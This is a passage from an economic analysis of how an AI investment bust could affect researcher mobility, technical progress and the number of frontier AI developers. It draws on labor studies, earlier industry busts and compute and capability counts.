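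The study covers ordinary startup workers, with about four years of experience on average. The strongest candidates on AngelList moved furthest toward established companies, perhaps because they had the best alternatives. Star AI researchers may do the same, even if they could easily find another job after a startup failed.

The pandemic was an unusual downturn that hit nearly every industry at once. But consumer confidence fell about as much as in the dot-com crash and recovered much faster, so Bernstein and colleagues think an ordinary recession could keep people away from startups for longer.

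### Does trouble at a large company create new ones?

Financial trouble can also push people out of established companies. *Destructive Creation at Work* (Babina, 2019) used US Census records to follow employees of publicly traded companies in 25 states and the District of Columbia. It looked at industries in severe downturns, with falling sales and share price losses of more than 30 percent over two years, and compared companies that had entered the same downturn with different amounts of debt.

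Within three years, about 1.5 percent of employees normally left to join a new company's founding team. In a downturn, extra debt equal to about 22 percent of a company's assets raised that share by 21 percent, or roughly three more people per 1,000. The likely reason is that a company struggling to repay debt can't fund all its good projects, so employees pursue some of them elsewhere. The effect was stronger in high-tech industries, and the new companies grew faster than typical startups.

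Both findings can be true, because Bernstein and colleagues studied people looking for jobs and Babina mostly studied people creating them. In a downturn, a few employees may leave to found companies and then have trouble hiring anyone else.

In Babina's data, a downturn alone had no clear effect on departures; the increase came from companies with a lot of debt. OpenAI's compute contracts could have an effect similar to debt. If they forced it to cut experiments, some researchers could no longer test their ideas there. They could take an idea for a drug or a coding tool to a small company, but an idea that needs thousands of chips would be much harder to pursue at one.

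In the worst crises, independent inventors may be unable to find funding. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti found in *Crisis Innovation* that local financial distress during the Great Depression caused a lasting fall in patents from technological entrepreneurs. Some inventors moved to established firms, and there was no immediate large-scale departure of inventors from the hardest-hit areas. If a severe AI bust also stopped investors from funding startups, researchers might therefore move to large companies, even if a milder bust would lead more of them to found startups.

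### Would people leave the field?

After the dot-com boom, the drop in technology employment came more from newcomers than from experienced workers. Using French payroll records from 1994 to 2015, Hombert and Matray (2019) found in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* that the share of skilled labor-market entrants who started in information and communication technology rose from 17 to 31 percent during the boom, then fell back to 19 percent. Experienced workers contributed very little to the swings in the sector's employment.

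People who started in the sector between 1998 and 2001 initially earned 5 percent more than similar people who started in other sectors in the same years. By 2015, they earned 6 percent less. Over their first fifteen years, they earned about €18,000 less in total.

Losing a job in the bust explains little of the relative decline in pay, because almost all of it happened while people stayed in the same job. The decline affected people in technical jobs but not those in management or business jobs. People who joined the sector after the bust, from 2003 to 2005, had no lasting pay gap. The simplest explanation is that technical skills from the boom went out of date. Hombert and Matray (2026), in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, reach the same conclusion and add that money during the boom went disproportionately to companies whose workers' productivity later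 fell the most.

If AI followed this pattern, most experienced researchers would stay in the field after a bust, but fewer graduates would enter it. The effect on research would grow over several years as developers tried to replace researchers who left. Research skills may also go out of date faster in AI, especially if AI systems take over more of the work.

AI researchers would find it hard to move to other technology jobs. SignalFire (2026), a report by a venture capital firm, puts overall tech hiring at 75 percent of its pre-pandemic level. Universities have open posts, but they can't offer much compute.

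Some researchers could leave the United States and keep working on AI elsewhere. The share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4 percent in 2022 to 34.2 percent in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, according to a Carnegie study summarized in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Much of this shift, which happened during an American boom, came from Chinese researchers choosing to work in China. A bust confined to American companies would give them another reason to do so.

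### Where have AI researchers been moving?

Researchers' recent job moves show what attracts them in a boom, but not what they would accept in a downturn. The research company Zeki Data tracked 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies, using public information that may miss some people. The table shows Zeki Data's figures, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

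| Company | People hired for each one who left | Annual staff growth since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152 percent |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97 percent |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27 percent |

In the spring of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, at least 60 percent joined another large developer, with 25 percent going to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind had Google's cash and compute throughout, but these weren't enough to keep them. Staff cited low morale, a shift from open-ended research to products, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public.

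Anthropic already led DeepMind and OpenAI in employee retention in 2025. It had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent and 67 percent respectively, according to SignalFire figures in Fortune (2025). Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

Well-known researchers have been able to raise large sums for new companies:

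- David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. It later added six people it calls cofounders, including DeepMind veterans, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.
- Former DeepMind researchers at Emulate were in talks in September 2026 to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.
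- Miles Wang left OpenAI to start a drug discovery company and was in talks to raise $200 million before it had a name or a product, according to Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*.
- Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop. By early December it had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

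These would total about $3.2 billion if the talks fully succeeded, or 7 percent of the cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. The founders have taken valuable knowledge with them, but they can't buy nearly as much compute as their former employers.

New companies can also lose their founders quickly. Keenable, an automated count of press reports, lists 30 researchers who moved directly between ten frontier developers from January to early September 2026. Ten of them left Thinking Machines, including five cofounders who returned to OpenAI, even though the company had raised $2 billion only the year before. The count is rough and leaves out unannounced moves.

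Large companies may not keep the people they hire through license-and-hire deals. Google brought Noam Shazeer back through its deal with Character.AI, but he left for OpenAI less than two years later.

### What happens when pay in shares loses its value?

AI developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest over several years, so employees who leave lose the unvested part. OpenAI has offered more pay in shares than its competitors, along with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

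Suppose a researcher has $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, or $1 million a year. If the share price falls by 60 percent, the shares are worth $400,000 a year. A competitor that matches the researcher's salary and adds $600,000 a year in cash now has the better offer. To restore the original value, the employer would have to grant two and a half times as many shares, which would dilute its other shareholders. Stock options can lose even more, because an option to buy shares at $100 isn't worth using when they trade at $60.

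A fall in AI share prices would also make share-based offers from other companies less attractive. Companies that can pay in cash would have the advantage. DeepMind staff told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft were already making cash-heavy offers. Startups would struggle most to compete, since they would have little cash and their shares would look riskier. Some researchers might still stay where they are because they expect their employer's share price to recover, which could make a new grant at the low price very valuable.

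Anthropic's listing in November 2026 lets its employees eventually sell their vested shares without waiting for a private sale, so those who are already rich may feel free to start a company or stop working. OpenAI's employees are still waiting for its listing. If a crash delayed it, some would stay for the payout, while others would decide it was no longer worth the wait.

### Does access to compute keep researchers at large companies?

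Compute is a strong reason to join a large developer even when pay is similar. Several professors left American universities for Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, largely because universities couldn't provide enough computing power, as 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who joined AI companies on academic leave to stay at those companies. He said it would be hard to give up a company's resources to do research with students who have very little equipment.

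A shortage of money could leave startups with too few chips, which would give their researchers more reason to join a company like Google. Cheaper chip rentals would help startups keep some of these people, but probably not those who work on the largest training runs.

### Can researchers legally move?

Noncompete agreements stop employees from joining or founding a competitor for a set period, usually one or two years. In Babina's study, the increase in departures to new companies came mainly from states where these agreements are harder to enforce. The study had no data from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. California law voids almost all noncompetes, so researchers there are unusually free to leave a struggling developer. DeepMind is based in London, where courts can enforce reasonable noncompetes, so some of its researchers might have to wait before joining a competitor.

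Visas make it harder for some researchers to change jobs even where noncompetes don't. A researcher on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, needs an employer as a sponsor, and a new employer has to file its own petition. Someone who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another or make other arrangements. A large company with immigration lawyers is therefore a safer choice than a startup that might run out of money, and founding a company is harder than joining either. In a bust, visas would tend to push foreign researchers toward established employers, or out of the country if those employers had stopped hiring.

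### What would each kind of shock do?

If only lenders withdrew, most researchers would probably stay put. Their shares would keep much of their value, and famous founders could still raise money by selling shares. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion raise was disclosed about two months after the October selloff, and Emulate was seeking money in the same month that AI borrowing collapsed. Trouble at the indebted neoclouds would push out more data center engineers than frontier researchers. A long credit shock could still draw some researchers to Google or Meta if it delayed smaller developers' data centers.

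A large fall in share prices would favor consolidation over new startups. Staff would give up less money by leaving an AI developer, but startups would be harder to fund. Companies with cash and compute, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and perhaps Anthropic, would be the most likely to gain researchers. Some researchers would still found companies, particularly if OpenAI had to cancel their projects, but most of those companies would probably be too small to train frontier models.

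The prediction is less certain if customers also leave. Google and Microsoft could then afford to hire researchers but would have less reason to. New graduates would probably be the first to look for work outside AI, as they were in France after 2001.

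## What happened to technical progress after earlier investment busts?

Wheeler warns that a bust could let the strongest AI companies absorb the rest. The warning is based on the history of the railroads, which consolidated after their busts. That consolidation does not show whether railroad technology then improved more slowly. The table covers both consolidation and technical progress after several earlier busts. For railroads, it measures progress by productivity, the traffic carried for a given amount of labor, equipment, track and fuel.

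| Bust | Number of firms | Speed of improvement | View it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1873 | 89 of 364 railroads went bankrupt, but most lines kept running | Productivity grew 4.6 percent a year from 1859 to 1870 and 2.1 percent in the 1870s | Slowdown, weakly |
| US railroads, 1893 | Seven groups controlled two-thirds of the track by the early 1900s | Productivity grew 2.3 percent a year in the 1880s and 2.7 percent in the 1890s | Consolidation |
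| US telecommunications, 2000 | The seven largest landline companies became four by the end of 2006 | Capacity of the best optical systems roughly doubled each year before the bust, then grew about 20 percent a year | Both |
| Memory chips, 1990s to 2013 | About 20 makers became three large ones | Capacity per chip grew about 59 percent a year until the mid-1990s and 15 percent a year from 2014 to 2019 | Both |
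| AI research, 1970s and late 1980s | Many university groups lost funding, and most makers of specialized AI computers disappeared | Training compute doubled about every 20 months throughout | Neither |

Most of the busts left fewer companies, but their effect on technology varied, depending largely on whether the technology needed the money that had disappeared.

### Railroads

American railroads relied on borrowed money much more than the largest technology companies do now. In an interview with Thompson (2025), *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, the historian Richard White says a railroad might receive only $75 or $80 for a bond on which it owed $100. When investors stopped buying such bonds in 1873, construction fell from about 7,500 miles of new line in 1872 to about 1,600 in 1875, and it didn't recover until around 1880.

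The slump is easy to miss in figures for the whole decade. *Railroads In The 1870s*, by the railroad writer Adam Burns, reports that the network grew from 52,922 miles in 1870 to about 93,200 in 1880. Similarly, a five-year pause in AI would matter a great deal even if ten-year growth still looked impressive.

Technical progress on the railroads probably slowed less than construction did. In the 1870s, for example, railroads adopted the automatic air brake, which made long trains easier to stop. Their productivity grew less than half as fast that decade as in the 1860s, but growth in the 1860s was unusually fast. In the 1850s, productivity had grown by only 1.8 percent a year.

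The bust of 1893 put more of the network into bankruptcy. *Railroad Reorganization* (Daggett, 1908) reports that courts took over more than 27,000 miles of railroad that year. By December, receivers (court-appointed managers) were running 24 percent of the country's mileage, according to the business weekly Bradstreet's.

Railroads often survived bankruptcy after creditors gave up part of what they were owed, as the Baltimore & Ohio and the Northern Pacific did. Others lost their independence, including several bankrupt lines that the banker J.P. Morgan combined into the Southern Railway. This was one of the mergers behind the consolidation that Kshirsagar describes.

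Measured in 1909 prices, railroad investment fell 39 percent, from about $4.1 billion in the 1880s to $2.5 billion in the 1890s, and the mileage added fell from roughly 70,000 to 30,000. Yet productivity grew slightly faster in the 1890s, and the weight of a typical locomotive rose from 45 tons to 58. Some of the productivity gain came from running more traffic over existing track, which isn't technical progress, but better rails, cars and locomotives account for at least half of the productivity growth between 1830 and 1910.

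Progress didn't speed up when investment returned, either. Railroad revenue rose from $1.3 billion in 1899 to $2.3 billion in 1906, and Daggett notes that the strong companies spent enormous sums on improvements. Yet productivity growth slowed to 1.4 percent a year between 1900 and 1910.

The 1890s are therefore the best historical example of the full consolidation view, because railroads ended up with fewer independent owners but technical progress did not slow. However, a railroad could improve without expanding, by replacing an old locomotive with a more powerful one, while frontier AI has improved largely through greater scale. Miles of track built may therefore be a better guide for AI than railroad productivity, and construction fell sharply after both busts.

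### Telecommunications

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fiber than their customers needed. By common estimates, less than 5 percent of the long-distance fiber was in use in 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt that year with about $41 billion of debt. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, failed with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million.

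The largest telecom mergers came years after the bust. SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, Verizon bought WorldCom's successor in January 2006, and the new AT&T bought BellSouth at the end of that year. If AI followed the same timetable, the biggest takeovers would come four to six years after a crash, so the scarcity of neocloud takeovers by December 2026 is only weak evidence against the consolidation view.

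Internet users benefited from the bust. The price a network paid to send one megabit per second across the wider internet fell from about $675 a month in 2000 to about $75 in 2005 and $5 in 2010. Companies such as YouTube could build businesses on fiber that others had laid.

Fiber became cheap, but the technology improved more slowly than before. Peter Winzer and other engineers at Bell Labs have estimated that the capacity of commercial optical systems roughly doubled every year in the late 1990s and then grew by about 20 percent a year. One reason was that engineers had already used the easiest ways to put more signals on a fiber. The bust probably contributed too. Equipment makers lost most of their orders, and Nortel, one of the largest, cut its staff from about 95,000 to 35,000. Phone companies with thousands of miles of unused fiber also had little reason to pay for faster equipment.

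A surplus of AI chips could have the same effect on Nvidia, which would sell fewer new chips and have less revenue to spend on designing the next generation.

### Memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. Its makers have to commit billions of dollars to factories years before they know what the chips will sell for, and prices have repeatedly collapsed. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009. Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it the next year. That left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with more than 90 percent of the market.

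The three survivors kept improving their chips, as the consolidation view predicts, but more slowly than the industry did when it had more companies. Until the mid-1990s, the capacity of a leading chip quadrupled every three years. Between 2014 and 2019, it only doubled, from 8 to 16 gigabits.

The slowdown in DRAM began in the late 1990s, when there were still many makers, so consolidation can't be the main cause. A DRAM cell stores information as an electric charge, and it is difficult to make a smaller cell hold enough charge, so shrinking the cells would have become harder whether 20 companies made them or three.

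Capacity per chip also does not reflect one of the survivors' most important advances, high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips on top of each other to move data faster. SK Hynix introduced it in 2013. One stack could move about 128 gigabytes a second in the first products and about 1,200 by 2024. The leading AI chips now depend on this memory.

SK Hynix might not have been around to make stacked memory. In 2002 the company, then called Hynix, was surviving on help from its creditors. Micron offered more than $3 billion in shares for its memory business, but Hynix's board turned the offer down. Micron might have developed stacked memory just as quickly with Hynix's engineers, but the case shows that a company that seems to be failing during a bust can lead its industry a decade later.

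### Earlier cuts in AI funding

AI has had two long funding slumps, often called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also cut its AI funding in the 1970s. The second slump began in 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough to replace Lisp machines, which were computers built for AI programs. The Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed, and DARPA made further cuts.

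The growth of training compute did not obviously slow during either slump. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates for well-known AI systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months from 1952 to 2010. They had little data for the early decades, so they could have missed a pause of a few years.

Large companies also kept some research going with their own money. DARPA's speech recognition program ended in 1976, but IBM continued to fund a group whose statistical methods later came to dominate the field. In 1989, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten zip codes. People who expect Google to sustain AI research through a bust can cite both examples.

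The AI winters are a poor test of whether a financial shock would slow AI progress, because AI researchers used computers that other customers had paid to develop. Chips got cheaper and faster whether or not DARPA funded AI. Today, AI developers and the companies that serve them are Nvidia's main customers, so a cut in AI spending would also reduce the money for developing better chips.

The early trend, a doubling every 20 months, suggests how fast compute might grow if AI budgets stopped rising. It equals about 52 percent a year, close to the 49 percent that better chips now add for the same money and far below the recent fivefold annual growth in compute for frontier training runs.

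### Does losing credit reduce innovation?

In a historical case, the effects of a shortage of money are hard to separate from those of everything else that goes wrong in a bust. Some studies separate them better by comparing places or companies that were similar except in how much credit they lost.

*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022), a later version of *Crisis Innovation*, studies how bank distress affected patenting during the Great Depression. It compares US counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties in the same state where none did. Patents by independent inventors had followed similar trends in both groups before 1930. Afterward, they fell 13 percent more in the counties with suspended banks, and the gap lasted 70 years.

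Patents by large established firms in the harder-hit counties increased compared with those of large firms elsewhere, while patents by new firms fell. Much of the increase came from young and inexperienced inventors, whose independent work had declined the most. This suggests that large firms hired people who could no longer invent on their own.

The inventions that were still patented also seem to have been better. In Chicago, which had the highest bank failure rate of any American city, total patents fell 29 percent in the 1930s. But later patents cited Chicago's patents from that decade 34 percent more often than its patents from the 1920s. In an earlier draft, Babina and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Harder-hit counties had fewer patents but no measurable fall in total citations.

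This is good evidence for the consolidation view, but citations are only a rough measure of an invention's value. The method also compares counties with each other, so it would miss any loss that the Depression caused everywhere at once. The crisis sped up a national shift from independent inventors to firms that was already happening, and the draft attributes at most 11 percent of that shift to the crisis.

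The economists Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas (2014) studied companies that already had research laboratories when the Depression began. Companies in places where banks were in more trouble produced fewer and less influential patents. The effect was greatest in industries that needed a lot of capital and outside finance. The national effect was limited because many of the research companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

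Frontier AI has little of that protection. It needs more capital than almost any research in history, and developers all over the country raise money from the same few markets. A company like OpenAI looks much more like the laboratories that suffered, although Alphabet looks more like those that didn't because it can pay for most of its own research.

*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, a study by Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues of 13,000 French companies from 1994 to 2004, supports this. They identified companies with limited access to credit from records of failure to pay suppliers on time. In bad times, companies with good credit shifted their investment toward research, which makes sense because research brings returns later and there is less other work to do. Companies with poor credit shifted their investment away from research.

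The companies with poor credit also didn't make up the loss, because the research share of their investment fell steeply in recessions and rose by less in good times. If AI developers did the same, a short credit shock could leave a lasting gap between those that had cash and those that had to borrow. However, the pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security. Lenders can take AI data centers as security, as the loan for Meta's chips showed, but not AI experiments.

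### What would be left after an AI bust?

Kshirsagar argues that investors lost money in the railroad, electricity and telecom busts, but the public kept the benefits. When Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, investors lost more than $2 billion, yet power plants from that era ran for 40 or 50 years. Kshirsagar doubts that AI chips would provide a similar lasting benefit, because they are short-lived.

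Kshirsagar's second reason is that AI providers can keep more of the benefits than railroads and electric utilities could. Those companies eventually had to charge regulated prices. They knew little about what their customers did with the service and rarely competed with them. An AI provider can set its own prices, see which of its customers' products are succeeding, and launch a rival product. Kshirsagar acknowledges that this could make a bust less likely, since owners that keep more of the gains have a better chance of earning back what they spent.

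Almost all of a railroad's track would survive a three-year halt in investment, but the amount of compute that survived would depend heavily on how long chips last. Suppose chip purchases had been growing by 84 percent a year, as in the earlier example, and then stopped for three years. If chips last three years, none would be left. If they last six, the period over which Alphabet spreads their cost, about 86 percent would remain, because most of the chips would be recent purchases.

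Other parts of the buildout, such as buildings and power connections, last longer, so a bust would leave the slowest part of the work already done. Published research doesn't wear out either. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could help newcomers as unused fiber did after 2000, by giving them something valuable that they didn't have to pay for. The models would be useful for building products, but a newcomer couldn't reach the frontier with them unless it could also afford large training runs.

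Even very durable chips wouldn't keep frontier AI advancing at its recent pace. Unused fiber could absorb years of growth in internet traffic because telecom companies had built at least 20 times what they needed. Traffic that doubled every year would take more than four years to fill that capacity, while training runs that grow fivefold a year would use up a, proportionally, equal surplus of chips in less than two. Microsoft had no such surplus in late 2026, when demand still exceeded what it could supply.

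## How many developers are at the frontier?

A bust could close dozens of AI startups without removing any frontier developer, so testing the consolidation view requires counting the companies at the frontier. In late 2026 there were about five by training compute, six by capability, three by ownership of chips and two by revenue.

| Developer | Has trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP | Distance behind the best model | Share of the world's AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 |
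|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost certainly | Under a month | Very little | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | None | Very little | About $81 billion |
| Google DeepMind | Almost certainly | Under a month | About 25 percent (Google) | No comparable figure |
| xAI | Yes | Up to 4 months (July) | About 3 percent | No comparable figure |
| Meta | Probably | About 3 months (September) | About 10 percent | No comparable figure |
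| Moonshot AI | Probably not | About 3 months | Unknown | No comparable figure |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Probably not | About 6 months or more | Unknown | No comparable figure |
| **Count** | **5** | **6** | **3** | **2** |

### Training compute

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about half the compute used to train GPT-4. They came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and Inflection, which has since stopped training large models. That threshold is now too low to identify the frontier.

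A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is more useful. The first model known to pass it was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would pass it by the start of 2027. Outsiders cannot confirm that number because the companies have published little about training compute since early 2025.

Their chips provide indirect evidence. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. xAI, which had the least compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s. All five could therefore easily have passed the threshold, and probably have.

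The leading Chinese developers probably haven't crossed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 30 trillion tokens of text would require about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to that, but it would have to use more than four times as much compute to make up the difference.

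But training compute is a poor guide to capability. Grok 4, from July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, are less than a point apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, though Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

### Capability

A developer's lag is the time between the release of its model and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. A lag of six months or less is a reasonable definition of "close to the frontier", but the number of developers that meet it can change quickly.

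In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests in areas such as coding and science. By mid-July, xAI, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai did too, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches Z.ai's score of 51 to a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. All six developers were therefore no more than about four months behind.

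Google DeepMind was missing from that group. On October 27, its best model was still eight points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a new version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. A count in July would have excluded a developer that ranked first three months later.

By late November, Anthropic was back in first place with Claude Fable 5.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) were within about a month of the frontier, and three more (Meta, xAI and Moonshot) were within six months. Meta is in the second group because its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' index in September, two points below a model Anthropic had released in June.

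Z.ai is the hardest developer to classify. Its June model was only 3.4 months behind on general tests, but its newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed models range from about three to ten months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

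*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't see in advance. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results are probably closer to what a customer would notice. About six months is a sensible middle estimate.

Artificial Analysis' October update to its index had a similar effect. The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one, which gives more weight to private tests.

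Kimi also makes open-weight models as a group look stronger than they are. It scored 46 in November, while the next-best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 33, according to Artificial Analysis. If Moonshot, which makes Kimi, ran out of money or stopped publishing its models, the gap between open-weight and closed models could widen a lot.

### Ownership of compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Of the five, only Google and Meta run a leading frontier developer. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). xAI's two main data centers add about 3 percent.

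Wheeler's warning that three companies control two-thirds of compute isn't comparable, because he was talking about cloud capacity in the United States.

China's data centers are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### Revenue and usage

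OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers known to earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI models. Google may be a third, but it sells its models alongside many other products. Meta and xAI are also parts of larger businesses.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is hard to measure because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, counted only 20 percent of such sales before 2026. The ranking may also differ by usage, since OpenAI serves around a billion people.

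### How concentrated is the field?

A simple count gives small and large developers the same weight. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) accounts for size by adding the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. It ranges from near zero, for a market with many tiny companies, to 10,000, for a monopoly.

Suppose five developers have shares of 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent:

35² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 2,650

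If the largest buys the smallest and keeps its customers, the index rises to 3,000:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, here 2 × 35 × 5 = 350. If the developer with 10 percent had bought the smallest instead, the index would have risen by only 100. Either purchase leaves four developers, but the first concentrates the market much more. Both results are well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines.

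The next table applies the index to Epoch AI's median estimates of compute use in December 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 percent | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 percent | 668 |
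| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 percent | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3 percent | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0 percent | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100 percent | 2,219 |

An HHI of 2,219 is equivalent to about 4.5 equally large developers. The HHI would be much lower if the market included everyone who uses AI chips, because these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

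Concentration can also increase without a merger. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that deal had been in force in December 2025, the index would have been about 2,360.

### What do the counts miss?

Capability scores leave out most unreleased models. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, appears in Epoch AI's data without a score. Safe Superintelligence isn't in any of the counts, however good its models may be. A shock could make this problem worse, because a developer short of chips might keep its best model for its own researchers, and its competitors would then seem to be catching up.

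The counts also treat developers as independent, though some rely on their rivals. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both own competing developers, and Google also invests in Anthropic. Google itself rents some computing capacity from SpaceX. If Google and SpaceX kept more chips for themselves, Anthropic could fall behind without anyone buying it.

Distillation, training one model on another's output, creates a less visible kind of dependence. A developer can use it to get close to the frontier cheaply, but may fall behind if the original developer fails or blocks its access. Six developers with similar scores may therefore represent fewer than six independent research efforts. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a model's performance comes from distillation. The practice also has influential defenders. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes an industry letter that urged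 policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful copying of models.

### How has the count changed since 2023?

In 2023, OpenAI was arguably the only frontier developer. Its GPT-4 came out that March and led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. No later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

The number of developers training at GPT-4's scale grew quickly. Only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, but 12 developers had done so by mid-2025, despite Inflection's exit. Chinese developers also became serious competitors, although Epoch AI found that they had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

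Even so, one or two developers at a time have led the Intelligence Index for most of the time since late 2022. It was unusual for as many as six to score above 50, as they did in July 2026.

More developers were competing near the frontier, but they depended on fewer owners of compute, as the five largest hyperscalers came to own a larger share of chips.

### What would show that a shock had consolidated the field?

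The clearest sign of consolidation would be the number of developers within six months of the leader falling from six to four or fewer and staying there for at least a year. A shorter drop would be weak evidence, because a developer can fall behind and recover, as Google did when it returned to first place. xAI may be the most likely to drop out, since SpaceX already earns money by renting chips to xAI's competitors.

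The tests would have to stay the same throughout. In October 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index quadrupled because the tests changed. This happened in the middle of the credit squeeze, so someone looking only at the scores might have blamed a shortage of money.

A shock might affect chip ownership sooner, because hyperscalers could buy failing neoclouds before any frontier developer failed. But the top five owners' share was already rising by about 1.1 percentage points a quarter, so only a faster rise would be evidence of a shock. At the existing rate, the share would reach about 80 percent by the end of 2027.

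A large takeover would clearly raise the HHI for compute use. If Google bought Anthropic, the index would rise from about 2,220 to 3,220. If Anthropic bought xAI's AI business with all its compute, the index would rise to about 2,610. Smaller changes would be hard to detect because, given the uncertainty about Google DeepMind's compute alone, the index could be anywhere from about 2,200 to 2,450.

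The other two measures are less useful. The list of developers that have ever passed a training threshold can't shrink, so a better count would include only those that trained such a model in the past year. Revenue can shift because of a single product, as it did when Anthropic's coding agents became popular.

A fall in the number of developers wouldn't show whether the survivors kept scaling. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued with four developers instead of six, that would support the full consolidation view. If the pace fell to seven points a year, the shock would probably have slowed progress as well.

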